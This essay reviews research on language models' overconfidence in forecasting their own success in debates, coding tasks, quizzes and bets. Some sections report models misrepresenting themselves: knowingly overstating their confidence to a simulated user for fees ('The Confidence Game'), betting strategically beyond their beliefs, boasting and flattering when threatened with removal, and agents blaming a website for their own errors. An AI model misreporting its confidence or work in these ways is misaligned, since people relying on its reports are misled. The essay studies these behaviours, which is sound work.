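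One incident in the poetry contest shows how an agent can come to expect too much. Opus 4.5 believed that its poem met every constraint, but ten of the lines had too many syllables. Several agents had relied on faulty programs to count syllables. Their confidence came from the wrong counts, and an agent could make the same mistake without generally overrating itself. This account relies on a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain errors.

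In an earlier Village contest, AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, agents repeatedly blamed the website when they had clicked in the wrong place or misread the board. An agent that blames the website for its failures has little reason to lower its forecast for the next game. GPT-5 never managed to log in and played no games. A sound forecast of its placing would have included that risk.

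Neither account mentions agents estimating their probability of finishing first, and the published results of Kaggle's *Game Arena* don't include such forecasts from its contestants either. On the prediction-market page *Which AI model will win Kaggle's chess tournament?* (2025), outsiders gave eight models chances that add up to 159%, although only one could win. Because the forecasters weren't contestants, self-favouring bias can't explain the excess. It may come from treating each model as a separate yes-or-no question in a market with little trading.

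The same problem could affect agents asked only about their own chances. Organisers could avoid it by asking every agent to divide 100% among all the contestants, including itself. They could then compare the chance each agent gives itself with the chance the other agents give it. If agents consistently rated themselves higher than their rivals rated them, the gap couldn't come from forecasts that don't total 100%. Organisers could then use the results to check whose estimates were closer.

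## Tasks without an opponent: predicted and actual success

Coding tasks and quizzes, unlike the debates and simulated conflicts, have both a stated forecast and an undisputed result, since a program, for example, either passes its tests or fails.

Tasks without an opponent also show whether a model is overconfident even when it has no rival. A debater that expects to win more often than it does may be overrating itself or underrating its opponent, whereas a model working alone can only misjudge itself or the task.

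### Forecasts before the work begins

Before each of their 1,140 Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues told the model to state, without solving the problem, how likely it was to solve it in a single attempt. The model then tried the task in a separate run. In the instructions, they warned the model that failing a task it had expected to solve would lead to "a very costly mistake".

Every model, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Greater general ability didn't reliably improve the forecasts. Overconfidence shrank as ability rose only among the Claude models. Their AUROC seemed to improve too, but from a low level, and most of them scored lower than several Llama and GPT models.

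Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before forecasting whether it would succeed. The forecasts are therefore quick guesses, and some models might have made better ones with time to think.

More recent models are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models for their chances of success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model saw only the task description. The average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, and by 38 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident. The debaters' opening forecasts were 23 points too high, which is within this range, so models can be that overconfident without an opponent.

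### Forecasts during the work

Barkan and colleagues also gave agents 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real problems in software projects. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it stated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. The researchers tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, counting different reasoning settings separately.

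All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last forecast forward, so the averages cover every task at every step, as the no-average-drift test requires. The Sonnet models fail that test because their average forecasts, already too high at the start, rose as they worked.

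The Sonnet models first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the first group and slowly on the second, so the forecasts for the two groups separated early and converged later. Several Sonnet models regained some of this ability when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, which surprised Barkan and colleagues.

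In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. One agent did the work, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. One of these made its estimate before the work began and could read the project's files but not run anything. Others read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and another reviewed the finished solution.

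| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work and jumped when a finished solution appeared. Claude's average forecast went from 10 points too low to 34 points too high. If the estimates were calibrated, every forecast in a row would equal the actual success rate.

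The fall in forecasts during the work hardly distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, even though it looks like growing realism. The average forecasts for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's forecasts even fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points).

Forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished solution did. The forecasts' AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, compared with 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51 for the reviews. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

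The advance forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of each model's actual success rate would have had. GPT scored 0.33, Claude 0.34 and Gemini 0.77, compared with 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17 for the constant forecasts. Gemini would also have scored about 0.77 by answering 99% every time, and its average forecast suggests that it nearly did.

### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

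Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a fresh copy that read the record as an outsider. The prompt told the copy to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which may by itself lower an estimate.

The two studies also measured progress differently. Kaddour and colleagues made their last mid-task check three quarters of the way through, before the work was complete. Barkan and colleagues' later averages include more and more finished tasks, each represented by the forecast the agent gave when it submitted its work. These forecasts are probably high, because an agent normally submits when it believes it has succeeded. Confidence also rebounded in Kaddour and colleagues' study once there was a finished solution, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

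Difficulty could also matter. SWE-bench Pro is the harder collection, and most attempts at it failed, so an assessor reading a typical record would have seen more dead ends and errors than in a set of easier tasks. The two studies also have no models in common, and the models themselves may behave differently. Questioning the working agent and a fresh copy at the same points in the same attempts would separate most of these explanations.

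Useful mid-task forecasts may be hard for anyone to make. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty on agents doing long research tasks, using five models and three benchmarks. The measures predicted failure only weakly until the work was 80–90% complete, then improved sharply. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so an unpromising start may have been weak evidence about the final answer. But if a task is this unpredictable, a good forecaster stays close to the base rate of success until the evidence arrives, and most of the coding agents gave forecasts far above it.

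### A drawing game played by models and people

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues had people and models play a game like Pictionary, guessing what sketches depicted. Players saw five practice sketches and learned the right answers, then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. After guessing those 20 without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right. The players were 164 people and two models from 2024, and each model played 30 times.

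| Player | Predicted beforehand | Actually correct | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Before the game, ChatGPT was on average as well calibrated as the people. Playing made the people's estimates slightly more accurate but made both models much more overconfident.

Gemini's forecast is the stranger one, given its likely results in the practice round. At its success rate in the main game, it would usually have got all five practice sketches wrong, yet it predicted that it would get half of the next 20 right. Gemini was better at judging which guesses were right than at predicting how many would be. It tended to be more confident in its correct guesses than in its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.79 for people, although it made only about 28 correct guesses in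 600.

Later studies in the same paper show that models aren't always overconfident. In a trivia game with 22 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 14.1 correct answers and gave 16.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted 14.8 and scored 13.2, but after the game it lowered its estimate to 13.7. GPT-4o predicted 17.1 and scored 13.8. The models answered the same questions, so the game alone can't explain why only some were overconfident.

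### Hard tests and easy tests

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the test is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their main analyses and gave 11 models six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones.

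One set, called LifeEval, varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each model was given an American's sex and an age the person had reached, guessed the age at death, and stated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true chance. The models' average stated chance was 34% for a margin of one year, when the true chance was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

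Michael and colleagues attribute the pattern to models adjusting their confidence too little for difficulty. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points and stated confidence by only 46. In one extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku's confidence averaged 80% and barely changed with difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models adjusted much better. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the pattern remained after Michael and colleagues excluded answers that showed signs of this.

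A test can also be hard for one model and easy for another. The models got very different results on the same 86 logic questions from a law school admission test.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% |
| o3 | 82% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 38% |

These figures measure a model's confidence in an answer it had just given, which may differ from its forecast before answering. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking models for their confidence separately, before they answered, significantly reduced overconfidence and made them more sensitive to difficulty.

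However, advance forecasts show a milder version of the same pattern. On the harder of the two benchmarks in *Blind Spots*, every model lowered its forecast, but by less than its success rate dropped, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared perceived and actual success for 12 models. For all 12, perceived success was higher relative to actual success on hard tasks than on standard ones. Its Claude model underestimated its success by 3 points on standard tasks but overestimated it by 20 points on hard ones. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which used a graduate economics exam, models could recognise the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

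How far predicted success exceeds actual success in any one study therefore depends as much on the tasks as on the model. Kaddour and colleagues chose tasks that their models solved at most 35% of the time. A model that predicted a 65% chance of success on every task would look badly overconfident on those tasks, but underconfident on tasks it nearly always solved.

### Training agents to predict their own failure

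Oppenheimer told Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that a chatbot might judge itself better after "thousands or millions of trials". In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with paid coding contracts, some models became less overconfident after seeing a handful of their recent failures, but all remained overconfident. Training can draw on far more experience than this because it changes the model itself.

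*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, in text games. The main game was ALFWorld, where the player completes household tasks by typing actions. At every step the model chose an action and stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. It tried each task six times, and training rewarded both success and accurate forecasts. The basic reward for accuracy was one minus the forecast's Brier score, so honest forecasts earned the most on average.

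Before training, its average confidence over all steps was 48%, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to attempts that succeeded. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts had more steps. Four versions of the training lowered the average confidence to between 8% and 16% and improved the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Always stating 5.7% would also score 0.054, and Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate.

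Discrimination is the better evidence that the model learned something more. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control version, rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy, reached only 0.71. The training didn't reduce the share of tasks the model completed. At the first step, the untrained model usually gave an uninformative 50%, while the trained versions could already partly predict which tasks they would fail.

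Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the training had taught the model which tasks it tended to fail, but it had not detectably improved the model's ability to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. In a second game, TextWorld, this ability did improve over the first few steps, but the gain disappeared when Hathidara counted the whole episode.

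This limits how much such training could improve win forecasts. An agent that knows which tasks it usually fails can choose its tasks better, just as a player can choose its opponents better if it knows which ones usually beat it. When a model plays a series of games against itself, the opponent is always equally strong, so its forecasts can separate wins from losses only by detecting how each game is going.

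### From the difficulty of a task to the chance of winning

Difficulty affects both players in a contest. Suppose two copies of a model receive the same programming problem. If only one solves it, that copy wins; otherwise, a coin toss decides the winner. Each copy has a 50% chance of winning, whether the problem is easy and each solves it 90% of the time or hard and each solves it 20% of the time.

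A copy that stated its chance of solving the problem as its chance of winning would be far too confident on the easy problem, where the two copies' forecasts would sum to 180%, and far too pessimistic on the hard one, where they would sum to 40%. Michael and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with overconfidence greatest on hard questions. Confusing the two chances could explain part of the overconfidence in the debates. Language models write fluent speeches easily, so a debater that considered only how well it could argue might well answer 73%.

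To forecast a win, a player must also estimate how well its opponent will do. In the drawing game, ChatGPT and the people were almost equally good, and beforehand each overestimated their own score by about 0.7 sketches. Suppose ChatGPT had played one of these people, with the higher score winning. If it had overestimated its opponent's score by as much as its own, the errors would have cancelled out. If it had judged its opponent's ability correctly but relied on its own predicted score, it would have put its chance of winning at about 62%, assuming bell-shaped scores and ignoring ties. Using its estimate after playing, 16.1 sketches, would have raised that forecast to 91%, even though the two were almost evenly matched.

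Comparing two models' own confidence doesn't reliably predict which would win a contest between them. On the logic questions, Llama 3.1 70B was more confident than o3, 90% to 82%, but o3 got more than twice as many right.

Models' forecasts respond only weakly to difficulty, which might also make them too high in even contests. If the LifeEval results followed a straight line between their two ends, models would state about 57% when their true chance was 50%. Models debating their own copies initially gave themselves a 64% chance of winning, so this could explain about half of the 14-point excess over 50%. But LifeEval tested guesses about lifespans, and the pattern may not hold for debates.

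Having copies of a model compete on easy and hard versions of the same task would help separate these explanations. If each copy's forecast reflects only how manageable the task looks, their predicted chances of winning should add up to well over 100% on the easy version and could add up to less than 100% on a hard enough one. If models predict that they will beat whoever they face, the total should stay above 100% on both.

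## How stakes and framing change the forecasts

A model playing a copy of itself has even odds under any instructions. If its forecasts differ between instructions, the cause can't be a change in its real chances. Prasad and Nguyen ran five variants of their self-matches, which makes the effect of wording fairly easy to see.

| What the instructions added or changed | Average opening forecast | Average closing forecast | Rise (points) |
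|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: the opponent is an equally competent copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| The chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| The opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% | 6.7 |
| Both debaters see the bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 |
| Reason from other perspectives | 71.0% | 76.7% | 5.7 |

In every version, the two copies' closing forecasts summed to well over 100%, with totals from 114% to 153%.

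### Telling a model that its chance is 50%

The standard instructions gave the debaters enough information to work out that their odds were even, but telling them outright that their chance of winning was 50% still changed their bets a lot. QwQ 32B's closing bets averaged 88.4% under the standard instructions. When it was told the odds, their average and standard deviation were consistent with eleven bets of 50% and one of 55%. o3-mini's average closing bet fell from 79.2% to 50%, with all 12 bets at exactly 50%.

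These two models seem to have repeated the 50% figure. It was the right average, but by the last bet they had read five of the six speeches. A debater with some idea of who was ahead would have bet above 50% in some debates and below it in others.

The overall opening average of 50.0% was partly luck, because low forecasts from Gemini 2.0 Flash (36.3%) and Qwen Max (43.3%) offset the 52.6% average of the other eight models. Those two models also account for half of the later rise, with Gemini ending at 53.9% and Qwen Max at 61.7%. Some of the rise therefore corrected forecasts that had been too low, although both models overshot. GPT-4o mini is a clearer example of a forecast that didn't hold steady, since it started at 57.1% and rose to 65.8%.

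A better test would be to put a false number in the instructions, such as a 30% chance for a debater facing its own copy. A model that only repeats numbers would answer 30%, while one that reasons about the match would give a different number. Prasad and Nguyen did not try this.

### Describing the opponent

In another variant, the instructions described the opponent as a highly skilled debater, although it was still a copy of the same model. The average opening forecast barely changed, and six of the ten models gave higher opening forecasts than they had when the opponent was described as their equal.

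Debaters facing other models, with neither description, opened with a forecast of 72.9%, so both descriptions may have had some effect. If so, "equally competent" and "highly skilled" each lowered the forecast by about 9 points. Any mention of a capable opponent may have lowered the forecast, regardless of how that opponent compared with the model.

Forecasts then rose less than in the standard version, which Prasad and Nguyen take as a sign that models are more cautious when they think they are relatively weak. The average closing forecast was also 4.6 points lower, mostly because of Gemma 3 27B, which ended at 53.3% instead of 85.8%. The other nine models ended about 2 points lower on average. Gemma's improvement followed a misleading hint, so it isn't evidence that Gemma had become better at judging the debate.

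### Showing the bets to the opponent

Making the bets public had almost no effect. A debater that bets 64% and is then shown that its copy bet the same has reason to lower its forecast, unless the copy might be bluffing. But the average forecast rose by 5.9 points between the first and second bets, slightly more than when the bets were private.

The published instructions for this variant include the sentence about an exact 50% chance, but the results tables label it as a version without that sentence. The tables are probably right, because o3-mini opened at an average of 72.1% here, but at exactly 50% every time in the variant that certainly included the sentence. If the models did see the sentence here, then making bets public almost completely cancelled its effect, which would be much stranger than an error in the published instructions. The released code should show whether the sentence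 was included.

Public bets could also encourage bluffing, and some debaters bet strategically even in private. One described a debate as "very close" but decided to bet higher to show confidence. Another expected its copy to bet high and planned to bet the maximum "to get the max dividend".

Unlike the Brier score, the payout rules did not reward debaters for stating their actual beliefs about their chances of winning. As Prasad and Nguyen describe the rules, the winner keeps its own bet and takes the loser's. Raising its bet therefore increases what a debater can lose but not what it can win, so the best bet is zero. On a looser reading, this is an ordinary bet at even odds, which favours staking everything whenever the chance of winning is above 50%.

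However, strategic betting probably explains only a small part of the overconfidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the bets in the standard self-matches with the debaters' private reasoning and rated 11.6% of them too high and 2.3% too low. About 4% of bets were rated more than 20 points away from the reasoning. Even if those were off by 50 points on average, every other mismatch was as large as its category allowed, and all the errors were upward, strategic betting would have added less than 5 points to the average bet. The average bet was about 19 points too high over the three rounds. Gemini rated 10.3% of public bets too high, so they were no more inflated by this measure. The estimate depends on Gemini's interpretation of the reasoning, and about half of the entries contained no number to compare with the bet.

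### Asking how the opponent could win

Confidence rose least, by 3.1 points compared with 11.1 in the standard version, when debaters were told to think through why they would win and also why their opponent could. Prasad and Nguyen present this instruction as a way to reduce overconfidence. However, these debaters opened 2.9 points higher than in the standard version, so they ended only 5.1 points lower, still 20 points above an accurate average. Seven models ended lower than in the standard version and three ended higher.

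Asking for other perspectives roughly halved the rise, but the closing average was higher than under the standard instructions, which shows more clearly why the rise alone is a poor measure.

Instructing the debaters to consider the opponent's case also probably did not help them tell who was winning. DeepSeek Chat's closing bets under that instruction averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, consistent with eleven bets of 70 and one of 65. It gave nearly the same forecast whether it won or lost. Its expected Brier score would be about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

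### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues could check whether a similar instruction improved judgment, because tests showed which of their coding agents' solutions worked. As an alternative to the standard review of a finished solution, they told the reviewing copy of the model to look for bugs and ways the code could fail before giving its estimate.

When most solutions fail, an instruction that lowers every forecast by the same amount will improve calibration without helping the reviewer distinguish working solutions from failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop in forecasts for working solutions with the drop for failed ones. If the instruction helped the reviewer distinguish them, forecasts should drop more for the failed solutions.

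| Model | Fall for working solutions (points) | Fall for failed solutions (points) | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 | 12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The bug-finding prompt simply made GPT more pessimistic about everything. A statistical adjustment to its standard forecasts, fitted to known results, left an average gap of 0.01 between forecasts and success rates, while the gap with the prompt was 0.30.

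Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more for tasks they failed than for tasks they completed, so they may have gained some insight, but with 100 tasks neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The reductions imply that forecasts averaged about 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, still 20 to 40 points above the actual success rates.

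One case shows how the instruction to look for bugs can help. A small change to the Open Library software, meant to add an extra identifier to search results, failed its tests. The standard reviewer had found the change plausible and given it an 85% chance of passing. The bug-finding reviewer had noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and had given it 25%.

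That reviewer had followed the code further. Bug-finding reviews averaged 23.4 steps and standard reviews 12.7, so the extra work may have mattered more than the wording. Requiring the standard reviewer to take as many steps would test this.

### Contracts that cost money to fail

Barkan and colleagues penalized overconfidence by offering each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. Declining cost nothing. The researchers selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The model learned the result of each contract it accepted, and it could see its earlier attempts and their results when considering the next offer.

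The prize and penalty never changed, so this experiment tests the effect of experience and says nothing about larger or smaller stakes.

Models that attempted tasks without screening them would fail half on average, but no model's average forecast fell to the correct 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose.

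Declining more work doesn't by itself make money here. If a model accepts a share *a* of the contracts and succeeds on a share *s* of those, its average profit per offer is

*a*(2*s* − 1) dollars.

Accepting every contract gives *s* = 0.5 and no profit, and so does accepting half of them at random. If the model accepts the half it considers more promising and succeeds on 60% of those, it earns 10 cents per offer. With perfect predictions, it would earn 50 cents per offer.

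The models that profited therefore needed some ability to distinguish the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. They mostly had this ability from the start, since their AUROC improved only slightly. For example, suppose a model forecasts 90% for promising tasks and 70% for unpromising ones. If it accepts every task above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it instead declines tasks below 80%, it makes a profit with the same forecasts.

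Barkan and colleagues estimated how risk-averse each model was and, on that basis, conclude that the models' choices were approximately rational given their forecasts. A risk-averse model can rationally decline a contract it gives a 70% chance of success, because it gives more weight to losing a dollar than to winning one.

The same choices could also arise if Sonnet had learned that its forecasts were too high and discounted them when making decisions, while still stating them. A loss-averse model that acts on its stated forecast of 70% can make the same choices as a model that states 70% but acts on 50%, so the choices alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

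### Raising the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, did vary the size of the penalty, but on exam questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. A model that believes it has a chance *c* of being right should answer only if

*c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1 point, as in the one-dollar contracts, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

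The models' stated confidence and willingness to answer barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. Their confidence had no reason to change, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct, but they should have answered fewer questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. It should have declined most questions, but its choices matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

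This seems different from the contract experiment, in which several models learned to turn down work. The studies used different models and tasks, and the models in the contract experiment could see their past losses. Models may also have a strong habit of answering exam questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that confidence does affect whether models abstain. Its instructions listed abstaining as a numbered answer option and included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, which may have made abstaining a more natural choice.

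As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked models to forecast their chances of winning the same game under different prizes or penalties. The deadlines in Payne's simulated crises don't isolate the effect of stakes, because a deadline also changes which strategies make sense.

Matches between two copies of the same model would suit an experiment that varies the stakes. Higher stakes might make a model try harder, but they should affect both copies equally, so the correct average forecast would remain 50%. If forecasts rose when the prize went from $1 to $1,000, something other than the odds would be influencing them.

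### Overstating the odds for gain

A model may also know its chances and report something else. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested this by telling a model its true probability of success on each task. The model then reported high or low confidence to a simulated user, who decided whether to give it the task. The model earned a fee whenever it got the task, even if it failed, but a failure could make the user trust it less in the next round.

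The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and on 56% of the hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail. If half of all tasks were easy, only 64% of its high-confidence reports would come from easy tasks. Poor self-knowledge can't explain the high confidence on hard tasks, since the experimenters had supplied the correct probabilities.

The result is an average over 100 combinations of the user's trust in the model and the weight the model was to put on immediate income. Raising that weight past the point where theory predicts more bluffing increased the share of hard tasks on which the model overstated its chances by 12 to 16 percentage points. So incentives can change reported confidence even when the true chances are known and fixed.

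The model exaggerated its confidence less than was most profitable in this game, though its exaggeration may still have been strategic, since overstatement was often profitable. When the most profitable strategy was to report high confidence every time, the model did so on 72% of hard tasks. It predicted that the user would accept a high report 68% of the time, but the user would always have accepted.

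Arghal and colleagues also ran the game with real mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances. When asked directly, outside the game, it stated 82.2% confidence on average and answered 72.6% correctly. Inside the game, its overconfidence doubled from 9.6 points to 19.2. The gap between its confidence on questions it got right and on those it got wrong also shrank, from 28.5 points to 13.9, which made its reports less informative. A user can subtract a known, uniform excess from every forecast, but this doesn't restore the lost information about which answers are more likely to be right.

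A similar motive could affect a model's win forecasts if its owner used them to decide whether to enter it in a tournament. That motive is less likely to explain the private bets in the debates, because nobody used those bets to decide whether a model should compete.

### Boasting under competitive pressure

Competitive instructions can also change how models talk about themselves. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models that a discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A language model rated their answers for exaggerated claims about the speaker's own work, attacks on opponents, inflammatory language and flattery.

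When four leading models of 2025 wrote persuasive essays, the combined score rose from 0.27 in an ordinary discussion to 1.18 under the competitive instructions, and the score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On questions with definite answers, the combined score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, perhaps because boasting is less useful when someone can check the answer. Adding a neutral judge that commented on the work after each round lowered the combined score for essays to 0.71.

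Ma and colleagues changed the stakes and the amount of competition together, so their results can't show which mattered more. They also measured what models wrote for an audience, which may differ from what the models would forecast in private. In the war game *Age of LLM*, the eventual losers threatened and boasted roughly as often as the winners. Asking for a private win forecast alongside each essay would show whether competitive instructions raise the models' forecasts or only change their language.

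### Whether actions match stated confidence

A model whose stated confidence is sincere should act on it. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then let the models bet on the same events at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet on it if the market's odds imply 40%.

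The models often bet against their stated beliefs. At most 79% of bets matched the stated belief under any combination of model and method, and in many cases most bets by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went against it. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so not knowing how to bet doesn't fully explain the mismatch. The bets weren't random either, because most went in the same direction when the researchers gave the models a different goal to maximise.

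The models may have revised their forecasts after seeing the market's odds. But a model that moved only part of the way from 60% towards the market's 40% should still bet on the event, because its forecast would still be higher than the market's. Betting against the event would be justified only if its forecast fell below 40%.

The size of a model's bet can indicate how likely its answer is to be correct. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their answers. About 99% of answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were correct, while answers with tiny bets were correct much less often. Betting produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy, so it mainly showed which answers the models were surer of.

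Newer evidence suggests that the most capable models are more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases involving kidney disease, social science experiments or the game Werewolf. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers then tested whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others.

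For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-back answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. Stated probabilities were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. Some decision questions posed the same choice in different words. For instance, acting when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often answered the two versions differently, but the strongest models did so much less often.

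This may explain some of the earlier inconsistency, since Pal and colleagues tested older models and Wang and colleagues included several small ones. But a model can act consistently on a belief that is far too optimistic, so consistency doesn't show that the strongest models' beliefs are accurate.

In Werewolf, most players try to identify a hidden werewolf among them. The models read records of games between other models and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf, so even these questions did not involve forecasting a win. The models were onlookers, much as they were when judging positions in the chess studies.

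Researchers could apply the same approach to a model's own contests by offering it a ticket that pays $1 if it wins. A risk-neutral model that believes it has a 73% chance of beating its copy should buy the ticket at any price below 73 cents, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents on average. If it refuses to pay 55 cents, either it is risk-averse or its stated forecast is higher than the probability it acts on. Offering a second ticket that pays $1 if it loses would help separate these explanations. A model that believes its 73% forecast should prefer the first ticket, while one that believes the odds are even should value both equally, however risk-averse it is.

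## Why forecasts lean towards winning: human players and model training

People also overrate their chances in contests, and psychologists have tested several explanations for this. Some of these could apply to language models too. There are also explanations that apply only to models, such as training that rewards confident answers.

### Human players also expect to win too often

In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, Meer and Van Wesep (2007) compared US college debaters' predictions with their results. The debaters gave themselves about a 65% chance of winning on average, compared with 72.9% for models that had just made their opening speeches against other models. The students' forecasts also varied far more than the models', so they could differ more between easy and hard debates.

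Experience made the students' predictions more accurate but didn't remove their overconfidence. Meer and Van Wesep take this as support for a theory that overconfidence persists because it is useful. A debater who expects to win may speak better, and this benefit can outweigh the harm from some bad decisions. But the same pattern would appear if debaters learned from experience which opponents were strong but learned nothing about their own bias, so it is weak evidence that the bias helps.

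Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to predict how they would place, and both groups overestimated their results. Apart from that bias, the poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses. The chess players' forecasts were informed, and stronger players forecast better than weaker ones. Chess involves less luck than poker, and its players know more about their rivals, but the chess players still did not use all the information they had.

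Chess players also overestimate themselves, even though ratings give them unusually good feedback. Heck and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed more than 3,000 tournament players, who on average put their true strength 89 Elo points above their rating. By the Elo formula, a player that much stronger than their rating would score 62.5% against an opponent with the same rating. The models' average opening forecast against copies of themselves was 64.1%. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, but a lean of this size clearly doesn't require anything peculiar to language models.

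Overconfidence can also affect what players do. In experimental wargames run by Johnson and colleagues (2006), people overestimated their success, and those who overestimated it most were more likely to attack. The simulated crises with language models included no win forecasts, so they provide no test of this link.

### Neglecting the rival

A player's chance of winning depends on the opponent as much as on the player, but people think mostly about themselves. *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions* (Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, 2003) showed this by changing things that affect every competitor equally. In one experiment, 89 students imagined wanting to finish in the top half of a class. Asked how an exam meant for graduate students would affect their chances, 70 thought their chances would fall, 17 expected no change and 2 thought they would improve.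 A harder exam can't lower everyone's chances, because half the class will still finish in the top half.

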